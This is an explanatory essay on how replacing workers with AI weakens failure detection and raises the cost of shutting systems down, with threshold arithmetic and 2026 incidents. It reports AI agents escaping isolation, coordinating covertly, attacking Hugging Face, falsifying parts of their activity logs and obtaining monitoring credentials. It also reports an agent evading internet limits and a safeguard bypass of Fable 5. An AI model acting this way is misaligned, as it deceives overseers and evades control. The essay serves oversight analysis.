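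Replacing workers with AI can weaken every step. When the grid company moves its operators to other work, fewer people look at the readings, and those who remain are out of practice at telling a fault from an unusual but sensible decision. The software may make more decisions in an hour than they could check in a week. The company also has fewer employees who could raise an alarm that its managers don't want raised. A payroll clerk who receives an order to pay a company that does not exist can refuse, ask a colleague or call a regulator. Managers could install an AI system that reports such orders, but that decision may belong to the same managers who gave the order.

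### Why people stop checking

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it is usually right, as when an operator no longer looks at the line readings. *Automation bias* means following a system's advice when it is wrong. An operator shows this bias if she sees that the readings contradict the software but follows the software anyway.

Bainbridge observed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured complacency in a simple flight simulation, in which volunteers steered, managed fuel and watched an automated engine monitor. The volunteers caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the monitor did not show this complacency.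 Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on having too much else to do, so companies that ask one person to oversee many AI systems may miss more failures.

Expertise gives some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate X-ray images of the breast next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. A company that loses its experts would probably be left with supervisors who are more easily misled by an AI system's mistakes.

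### More work than people can check

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviews code changes. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

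The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the shift | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
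| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the same amount of written feedback had to cover far more code. Together, the table and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers may have read some pull requests carefully before approving them without comment, so missing comments are an imperfect measure of lost attention.

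Reviewers also did not neglect AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the target was announced, the AI-labelled ones also drew about 9% more human comments. The main problem seems to have been volume, which would have strained reviewers whoever had written the code.

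*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", who rely heavily on coding agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference between them and everyone else.

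Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how closely people check code written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people, even though they were merged faster. But review comments don't always come from people. In the first paper's sample, agents wrote 72% of them.

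Reviewers may also relax their checks on the wrong work. When people work without AI, contributors who have little responsibility for a project's existing code wait longer for approval. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that when people work with AI, such contributors get faster approval and less scrutiny than even the core members. These contributors probably know the code least well, so their work would seem to need the most checking.

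### What flat revert rates show

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality at the company. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

Supporters of replacement can explain this by arguing that automated reviewers may have been as good as the people they replaced, or that human review may never have caught many faults, so reducing it did little harm. But developers revert a change only after someone notices that it is faulty. If replacement makes people less likely to notice faults, the revert rate could stay flat or fall while the number of faults rises. A hidden security weakness would not affect the rate until somebody found it.

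He and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons. They note that the company may have used AI for safer changes, and that reverts and follow-up fixes don't capture many defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit what developers could spend on it. Managers elsewhere could test review quality more directly by planting known faults in code and counting how many the reviewers catch before and after automation.

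### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

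OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own account make it possible to trace who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not grasp the importance of the messages |
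| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after a service used by the agents had failed | Staff took the service offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| Around 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in | Hugging Face contained it and disclosed it on 16 July |
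| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack about eight weeks after the first human observation. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

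Seeing the anomaly was the easiest step. People saw it in May, and software flagged it repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI failed mainly at understanding what the activity meant and explaining it to someone who would stop the tests. The company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

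The incident is therefore weak evidence that replacing workers makes failures harder to detect. OpenAI still had security staff, and they misjudged the first alert, so hiring more of them might have changed little. But a team inside the company had seen the message board a month before that alert, an example of what people close to the work can contribute. Their observation would have been more useful if the people handling the June and July alerts had known about it and had clear orders to halt any test in which agents escaped their limits.

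Outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI company has such orders. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to examine a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They found a named role with the power to expand the use of an AI system, but none with the power to cut it back. The documents also did not specify who was responsible for reporting incidents. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have filled these gaps internally, but a regulator could not tell from the published rules.

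Hugging Face did better at recognising the danger, but its response also suggests how much timing matters. The attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Detection took far longer in another of the year's AI incidents. Unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred in June but was not detected until August.

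### Blaming the right attacker

When Hugging Face published its report on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model was responsible. It found out four days later, when OpenAI discovered stolen credentials in an account its agents had used and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies were able to identify the model because both were willing to share what they had found.

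They might not have done so if their countries had been hostile to each other. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought the same attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the senior US officials who advise the president on national security, and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that retaliates against China for something an escaped AI system did could start a conflict while the AI continues to spread.

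Many participants thought that current capabilities would be inadequate. They wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan in advance. The exercise shows that noticing an attack is of limited use if nobody can identify its source. It cannot be used to estimate how often officials would blame the wrong party, because its designers decided what evidence the players saw.

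Replacing most workers would probably do little direct damage at this step, because attribution depends on a small number of specialists. It could do more damage later, if AI takes over the junior security jobs where these specialists learn their work.

### The case for automated monitors

The strongest reason to expect problems to be detected better after AI replaces workers is that software can read everything, which people never could. Even before AI wrote most of the code at He's company, human reviewers left no written comment on more than half of all pull requests. Adding a second software monitor is also much cheaper than hiring a second night shift.

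Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports this view. Language models sorted through the company's security data and picked out the signals that exposed the attack. Investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Commercial AI services blocked requests to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company used a model on its own computers.

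OpenAI makes a similar case. It had not applied its products' automated review system to the agents in the July tests. When it later ran the system on some of their records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew that those records contained an attack. A fairer test would also count false alarms on harmless work, since staff who receive hundreds of them may ignore a real warning. Someone would also still have had to act on the warning, which did not happen on 27 June.

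People also missed serious threats before AI agents arrived. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux computers, after spending about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. The compromised version was public for about a month before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor. He was measuring the speed of some database software and noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than they should.

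This case supports both sides of the argument. Human review failed, and a tireless automated monitor might have caught the code earlier. But Freund, who wasn't looking for an attack, noticed it because he was doing hands-on work and knew how fast a login should be. Someone has to decide in advance what an automated monitor should treat as suspicious, or at least what normal activity looks like, whereas people who work with a system every day sometimes notice things that nobody thought to list. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a human software maintainer also rejected malicious code. One success is weak evidence of how often maintainers would do so, particularly when they are as overloaded as the reviewers at He's company.

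### When monitors share the flaws of what they watch

A monitor can fail to catch an error in the system it watches if both have the same flaw (a common-cause failure). Suppose the grid company's switching software and its monitor are built on the same AI model, and that model is wrong about what happens to power lines in extreme heat. The software makes a dangerous decision, and the monitor approves it because of the same error. Buying the monitor from another supplier may help, but less so if both suppliers trained their models on similar data.

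A capable AI system could also interfere with the monitor. METR found that some agents in the July tests falsified small parts of their own activity records, although OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. Later that month, according to Axios, agents inside OpenAI's systems gained access to credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping, independent controls.

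Independence can also weaken without an attack. Carlucci and colleagues point out that automated checks usually judge each code change separately, so no single check will flag hundreds of individually acceptable changes that gradually undermine a safeguard. They also question whether a monitor that takes 30 minutes to report is fast enough for agents that can do a great deal in that time, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes.

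People can provide a different kind of check because they do not share a model's training or software. But they lose much of that advantage if they see only what another AI system has selected for them. METR's three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts they had to examine. They had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

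A small staff could keep some independence by reading a random sample of the original records. If 1% of a million records contain a fault that a careful reader would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even a company that has automated almost everything else could therefore discover widespread malfunction with little human work. Sampling would be nearly useless against a single act of sabotage, because if only one record in the million is bad, the same sample has a 0.03% chance of including it.

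## The cost of switching off AI systems that society relies on

Suppose the grid company's shift manager accepts that the switching software is at fault. She may still lack the technical means or the legal authority to disconnect it. Or she may have both but decide against it, because disconnecting the software would certainly cause a blackout, while the fault might turn out to be minor. Replacing workers with AI can remove the technical means, as when engineers take out manual switches. But it mainly affects the decision, by making a shutdown more disruptive.

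### Ability, authority and willingness

The technical ability to stop an AI system depends largely on where it runs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the tools that governments could use to halt AI. They saw no technical obstacle to controls inside data centres, such as switches that turn off the chips. They found no working prototypes of hardware that reports a chip's location or of ways to monitor personal computers. They concluded that an AI system is fairly simple to shut down if it runs only in data centres. They were unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers, and finding every copy might be impossible.

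Companies such as Anthropic run their most capable models in data centres and can withdraw them quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to the statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). The suspension therefore caused more disruption than the order required, because US nationals lost access too.

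The government issued the order under export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of such controls. Six days after the order, members of Congress from both parties wrote to demand its legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Export law is poorly suited to AI failure because it restricts who can use a model, and a malfunctioning model is dangerous whoever uses it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, both models would have kept running for Americans.

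The United States can already stop at least some leading models within hours, although its legal grounds are open to challenge. It is much less certain that anyone would be willing to stop a model that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on.

### How dependence feeds itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how society could become too dependent on AI to switch it off safely, without anyone choosing that outcome. Organizations first use AI for emails and office administration, then for whole projects, departments and supply chains. Managers who make decisions without AI fall behind competitors who let it decide. Once operations run at AI's pace, only more AI can keep up with them. People lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and eventually removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse. Armed forces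 have another reason to keep using AI, because a force without it would be no match for one that had it.

In Park and colleagues' model, people delegate more as their skills decline. Here speed also drives delegation, so training alone would not reverse it. Suppose the grid company's software reroutes power every few seconds, and neighbouring grids and electricity traders have automated to keep pace. An operator who has kept all her skills still needs several minutes for each decision. To put her back in charge, the company would have to run its lines well below capacity, so that fewer decisions were urgent, and persuade its neighbours to slow down too.

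Hendrycks and colleagues give no measurements for any of these steps, and stock markets are a partial counterexample. Computers trade far faster than people can follow, yet American rules automatically halt trading when prices fall sharply, as Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). These halts remain practical, probably because they are short and no trader falls behind a rival who keeps trading. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw a comparison with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, but power companies sometimes cut off a few districts on purpose to save the rest of the network. These brief or partial stops do not show that an economy built around AI could manage without it for a month.

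They also advise states to adopt AI throughout their economies and armed forces, and to integrate it carefully into military command, to avoid falling behind rivals. This advice is in tension with their account of dependence, because if that account is right, a state that follows the advice will find it harder to switch its AI systems off later.

### A rule for deciding when to stop

A simple rule makes the effect of dependence easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that leaving a system running leads to catastrophe, *L* the loss that stopping it would avoid, and *C* the cost of stopping it. If officials leave the system running, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If they stop it, they pay *C* whether or not the danger was real. On average, stopping is the cheaper choice when

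*pL* > *C*

and the threshold probability, above which they should stop, is

*p*\* = *C*/*L*.

In a hypothetical country, an AI system schedules freight, and a catastrophic failure would cost $1 trillion. While freight companies still employ human dispatchers, stopping the system would cost $5 billion, so stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. Some years later, the dispatchers are gone and stopping would cost $200 billion, which raises this threshold to 20%. An official who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in both periods should stop the system in the early years but leave it running in the later ones. Leaving it running would not be cowardly or negligent, because the expected loss of $100 billion is smaller than the cost of stopping.

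A higher threshold also requires better evidence. An official who only needs to know whether the risk exceeds 0.5% can act on a credible warning. To be confident that it exceeds 20%, she needs people who understand the system well, and they are harder to find once AI has replaced human workers. The weaker detection described earlier therefore matters more as shutdown becomes more disruptive.

The rule treats a loss of $1 trillion as 200 times as bad as a loss of $5 billion. The threshold should be lower for a country that could absorb many moderate losses but might not survive a very large one. The rule is also of little use for human extinction, because no sum of money is a convincing value for *L*. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, so officials would have to stop every system at the slightest suspicion.

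### What moves the threshold

Dependence on AI systems affects more than the cost of switching them off, and officials usually have options between stopping everything and stopping nothing. The table shows how some of these complications apply to the freight system.

| Situation | Expected loss avoided if the danger is real | Cost of stopping | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow dependence | $1 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% |
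| Deep dependence | $1 trillion | $200 billion | 20% |
| Deep dependence, with a larger possible catastrophe | $4 trillion | $200 billion | 5% |
| Deep dependence, and stopping works only half the time | $500 billion | $200 billion | 40% |
| Deep dependence, with a partial stop that avoids 60% of the loss | $600 billion | $10 billion | 1.7% |

A system that schedules all of a country's freight can do more damage than one that schedules a tenth of it, so *L* may rise along with *C*. If both rise in the same proportion, the threshold stays the same, and dependence does not make it harder to justify switching the system off. But *C* rises 40-fold in the example, so *L* would also have to rise 40-fold, to $40 trillion, to keep the threshold at 0.5%. That is more than the United States produces in a year.

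If most of the danger comes from a few uses, such as routing fuel and hazardous chemicals, officials can shut down only those. The last row shows that they could then act on much weaker evidence, even when society depends heavily on AI. A partial shutdown works better against a malfunction than against a hostile system, which might keep operating through whatever was left on.

Delaying a shutdown can be worthwhile when engineers can use the time to learn more. If they can find out within two days whether an alarm is false, and the chance of catastrophe in those two days is 0.1%, waiting has an expected cost of $1 billion. That is worth paying to avoid a needless $200 billion shutdown, as long as the system cannot copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

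Repeated delay is more dangerous. Suppose the annual risk is 3% in the first year, 6% in the second and 12% in the third, while the cost of stopping rises from $50 billion to $100 billion and then $200 billion. With *L* at $1 trillion, the thresholds are 5%, 10% and 20%. The risk is below the threshold each year, so an official who applies the rule one year at a time never stops the system. Yet the chance of a catastrophe over the three years is 1 − (0.97 × 0.94 × 0.88), or about 20%. Stopping in the first year would have cost $50 billion and avoided an expected loss of almost $200 billion. The official counts only the current year's risk, but continuing also commits her to later years in which stopping will cost more.

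The result also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. If the company that runs the freight system is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, however much damage it does to others. If stopping costs $5 billion, the company's threshold is 10%, compared with 0.5% for society as a whole. A government that orders someone else's system to stop is instead biased toward stopping, because the company and its customers bear most of the cost.

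### Shutdowns of last resort

Switching off an AI system is most damaging to society when the system has escaped and spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme responses, chosen because they have global reach and the United States might be able to take them quickly and alone: damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

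Vermeer found none of these options reliable. The electromagnetic pulse might miss much of the equipment that mattered while crippling power supplies, and other nuclear states could mistake it for the start of a war. The internet has so many routes that probably no single country could shut it down completely. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt finance, emergency services and industrial control systems. It would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. The specialised programs remain speculative and could themselves get out of control.

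In terms of the rule, these measures would do huge harm and have a low chance of success. Vermeer adds a condition that the rule leaves out: a measure must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep responding. If a society disabled its own communications and power but the AI kept running on protected machines, the society would be worse off than before.

His analysis is preliminary and deliberately narrow. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, and assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers. His results are therefore not evidence that people would be unable to stop a less capable system, or one they caught early. He concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and that preventing such a spread matters most.

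### Preparing society for a shutdown

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, concentrates on making shutdowns less harmful. He sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one facility. Class 1 restricts wider infrastructure, for instance by closing groups of data centres or parts of a network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which could harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water. He proposes that the damage needed to justify each class should roughly match the damage the containment would do. He also requires very strong confirmation of the threat before Class 2, which fits the rule, because a higher *C* requires a higher *p*. But he admits that such confirmation may not come quickly, so leaders could lack the time to collect the evidence that Class 2 requires.

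The cost of containment also grows the longer it lasts. If leaders restore power and networks while copies of a hostile system survive, the danger returns. Each measure therefore has to stay in place until investigators have removed the threat, and a hostile system has a strong incentive to delay them. An estimate of *C* based on a two-day shutdown could be far too low.

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when one is needed, because they would know that people will have food, medicine and some electricity. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes. In the freight example, preparation that cut the cost of stopping from $200 billion to $50 billion would lower the threshold from 20% to 5%. With a 2% chance each year of needing the shutdown, the $150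 billion saving would also be worth an average of $3 billion a year, even if leaders became no more willing to order one.

Preparation might also deter a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher argues that if people could survive a drastic shutdown, their threat to order one would be more credible, so a system considering a takeover would face more uncertainty. This is plausible for a system that weighs its chances and has time to wait. But he acknowledges that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway. Preparation could also lead a hostile system to hide for longer, or to attack the food stores and backup power first. He offers no experiment on any of this, so deterrence is a possible extra benefit but a weak reason to prepare, and the case for protecting food and power does not depend on it.

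Leaders who believe they can stop AI with little disruption may also allow companies to use it in more dangerous ways, much as drivers with better brakes may follow other cars more closely. A government could limit this risk by basing permission for such uses on shutdowns it has tested rather than on shutdown plans.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically when a system goes outside set limits. Officials weigh the consequences in advance, so a shutdown doesn't depend on anyone being willing to order it under pressure. If a circuit-breaker is damaged, he wants it to disconnect the AI by default. That is sensible for a trading program, but disconnecting the grid company's switching software could cause a blackout unless the company has a working fallback.

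Circuit-breakers also respond to sudden events, whereas dependence on AI builds up over years. Gruetzemacher calls this gradual loss of control "slow capture". It would not trigger a circuit-breaker, so regulators would have to measure regularly how much harm switching off the systems would cause, and act when it became too great.

### What the interruptions of 2026 cost

Several interruptions in 2026 give some idea of the effects of stopping AI at present. Claude Fable 5 was suspended after researchers at Amazon found a way round its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day, ending a 19-day suspension. Some American organisations had regained access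 to Mythos 5 slightly earlier.

The suspension mostly harmed customers and Anthropic, and did little direct harm to the government that ordered it. The customers who lost Mythos 5 were using it to defend software against attack, so the suspension also took away a safety tool. Some of the harm continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Subscribers received fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*.

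Even so, the suspension caused about as little disruption as such an order could. Anthropic had released both models only three days earlier, so businesses had not had time to reorganise around them, and all its other models stayed available. Under the threshold rule, so little disruption could justify acting on weak evidence. Anthropic maintains that the evidence was weak because the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The company had an interest in that conclusion, although it says that government testers also judged its safeguards very strong.

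ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI, had been in use for much longer when they all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, though a second disruption followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that disrupted some services for about three and a half hours. The website Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone, its highest number for the service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

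Users bore the immediate cost, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of it, because someone who could not generate a birthday card and a company that missed a delivery each count as one report. After a short outage, people can finish their work that afternoon, which they could not do if the service stayed off for a month. Multiplying the cost of a three-hour outage would therefore probably underestimate the cost of a long one, at least until people found other ways to work.

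The laboratories' own pauses lasted longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused the part of its training that prepares models for release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the company's models broke into real organisations during tests, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

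In September OpenAI went further and paused other training and testing of its most capable models. It also paused running them with access to tools. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the pause to an agent that evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

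| Interruption | Duration | What stopped | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension | 19 days for most users | Two newly released models | Customers and Anthropic |
| September outages | From about half an hour to several hours | Established services, in part | Users |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Some training | OpenAI |
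| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks | Some training and testing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Open-ended | Most work on its most capable models | OpenAI |

The pauses are good evidence that AI companies will sometimes accept a delay for safety, even in a competitive industry. But they are weak evidence of what would happen if a company withdrew a model that already handles businesses' orders or payroll, because pausing training mainly delays a product that businesses have not started using.

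These cases fit two explanations equally well. Stopping AI may be manageable even where people rely on it heavily, or these interruptions may have been manageable only because people did not yet rely heavily on what stopped. The long interruptions affected new models and training, while the interruption of established services was short. No government or company deliberately withdrew a widely used service for weeks, which would have better tested which explanation is right.

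Companies could tell the two explanations apart without waiting for a disaster by turning off an AI system for one working day each year and recording how much work they completed, how many mistakes they made and how long they took to catch up. If the same one-day stop disrupts work more every year, dependence is deepening, even if the company still considers the disruption acceptable. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the first test might be quite disruptive, but the programmers were still there and could presumably write code themselves. A company that had dismissed its programmers would learn more from the test but might be less willing to run it.

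### Switching suppliers

The strongest reason to expect that switching off an AI system will remain manageable is that customers can change suppliers. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its customers could use one of its other models or buy from OpenAI or Google. A grid company with software from two suppliers could disconnect one system and let the other take over. Stopping a system would then cause little more disruption than switching to another, so the threshold for stopping it would be low however much the company relied on AI in general. Competition between suppliers would protect society even if no one kept human operators.

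Switching to another supplier's AI system works well when only the first supplier has the problem and the customer has prepared. The second system needs access to the same data, staff have to test it on real work, and its supplier must have spare capacity, which may not be enough if thousands of customers switch on the same morning. Legal duties to plan the switch in advance can help.

The September outages show that a backup supplier can fail too. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on the simultaneous failures of Grok and Claude. Walker notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that it is unusual for the three large services to go down together. If each had a three-hour outage at random once a fortnight, all three would overlap about once in 160 years, or about once in 20 years if the outages were weekly. This makes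 a hidden connection worth investigating but doesn't establish one, because real outages are not spread evenly over the day and the year. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure reached other organisations, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages shared a cause.

Models from different suppliers can also pose the same danger, even if the suppliers share no equipment. When Anthropic tested the technique behind the Fable 5 order, every model it tried, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If that demonstration had been dangerous enough to justify withdrawing Fable 5, it would also have justified withdrawing the models that Fable 5's customers were switching to. An order covering all of them would have been much more disruptive, and the American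 government might have been unable to enforce it abroad.

Switching to another AI supplier therefore makes stopping one system less disruptive, but it helps much less when many systems must be stopped at once. A second AI supplier protects the grid company well against a bad software update. If a common-cause failure affects both suppliers, the company needs a fallback that uses neither.

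## Whether withheld human labour can stop a takeover

Workers, as well as officials, can stop an AI system. AI runs on electricity and computer chips, and people maintain the power stations, mine the raw materials and operate the chip factories. If these people all died or stopped working, AI systems would soon stop too, so an AI system that destroyed humanity or turned everyone against it would also destroy itself.

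Human labour is also a check on human rulers. Governments and companies need workers, officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and these people can refuse. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government needs troops who will help. If AI does the troops' work, he no longer needs their agreement.

Either protection could disappear first. An army could replace its soldiers while AI systems still relied on human miners, or AI systems could learn to maintain themselves while human police still patrolled the streets.

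### When AI systems could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a test for when AI systems no longer need people. AI is *self-sufficient* if AI systems could still make copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. At first the AI systems might multiply by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

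The result of the test depends on how companies use AI as well as on what AI can do. An AI system may be capable of running power stations with robots, but if the people still running the stations died, it might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

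Part of the disagreement is about robot hands. Lee argues that dancing is easier for robots than picking up an object without crushing it, because human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, so hands alone may not delay self-sufficiency for long.

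Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Six years before the debate, Lee saw delivery robots at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no technical breakthrough, but they have spread slowly, possibly because of the cost of maintenance. He expects most companies to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest.

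Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Simple arithmetic supports him. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, and no robot wore out, there would be about 10 million robots after 10 years and 100 million after about 13. If output tripled every year, there would be 100 million after nine. Cotra's forecast therefore requires extremely fast growth, far fewer robots than Lee assumes, or some other technology. She takes the last possibility seriously, because very capable AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines modelled on living cells. Robot production figures are no guide to how likely that is.

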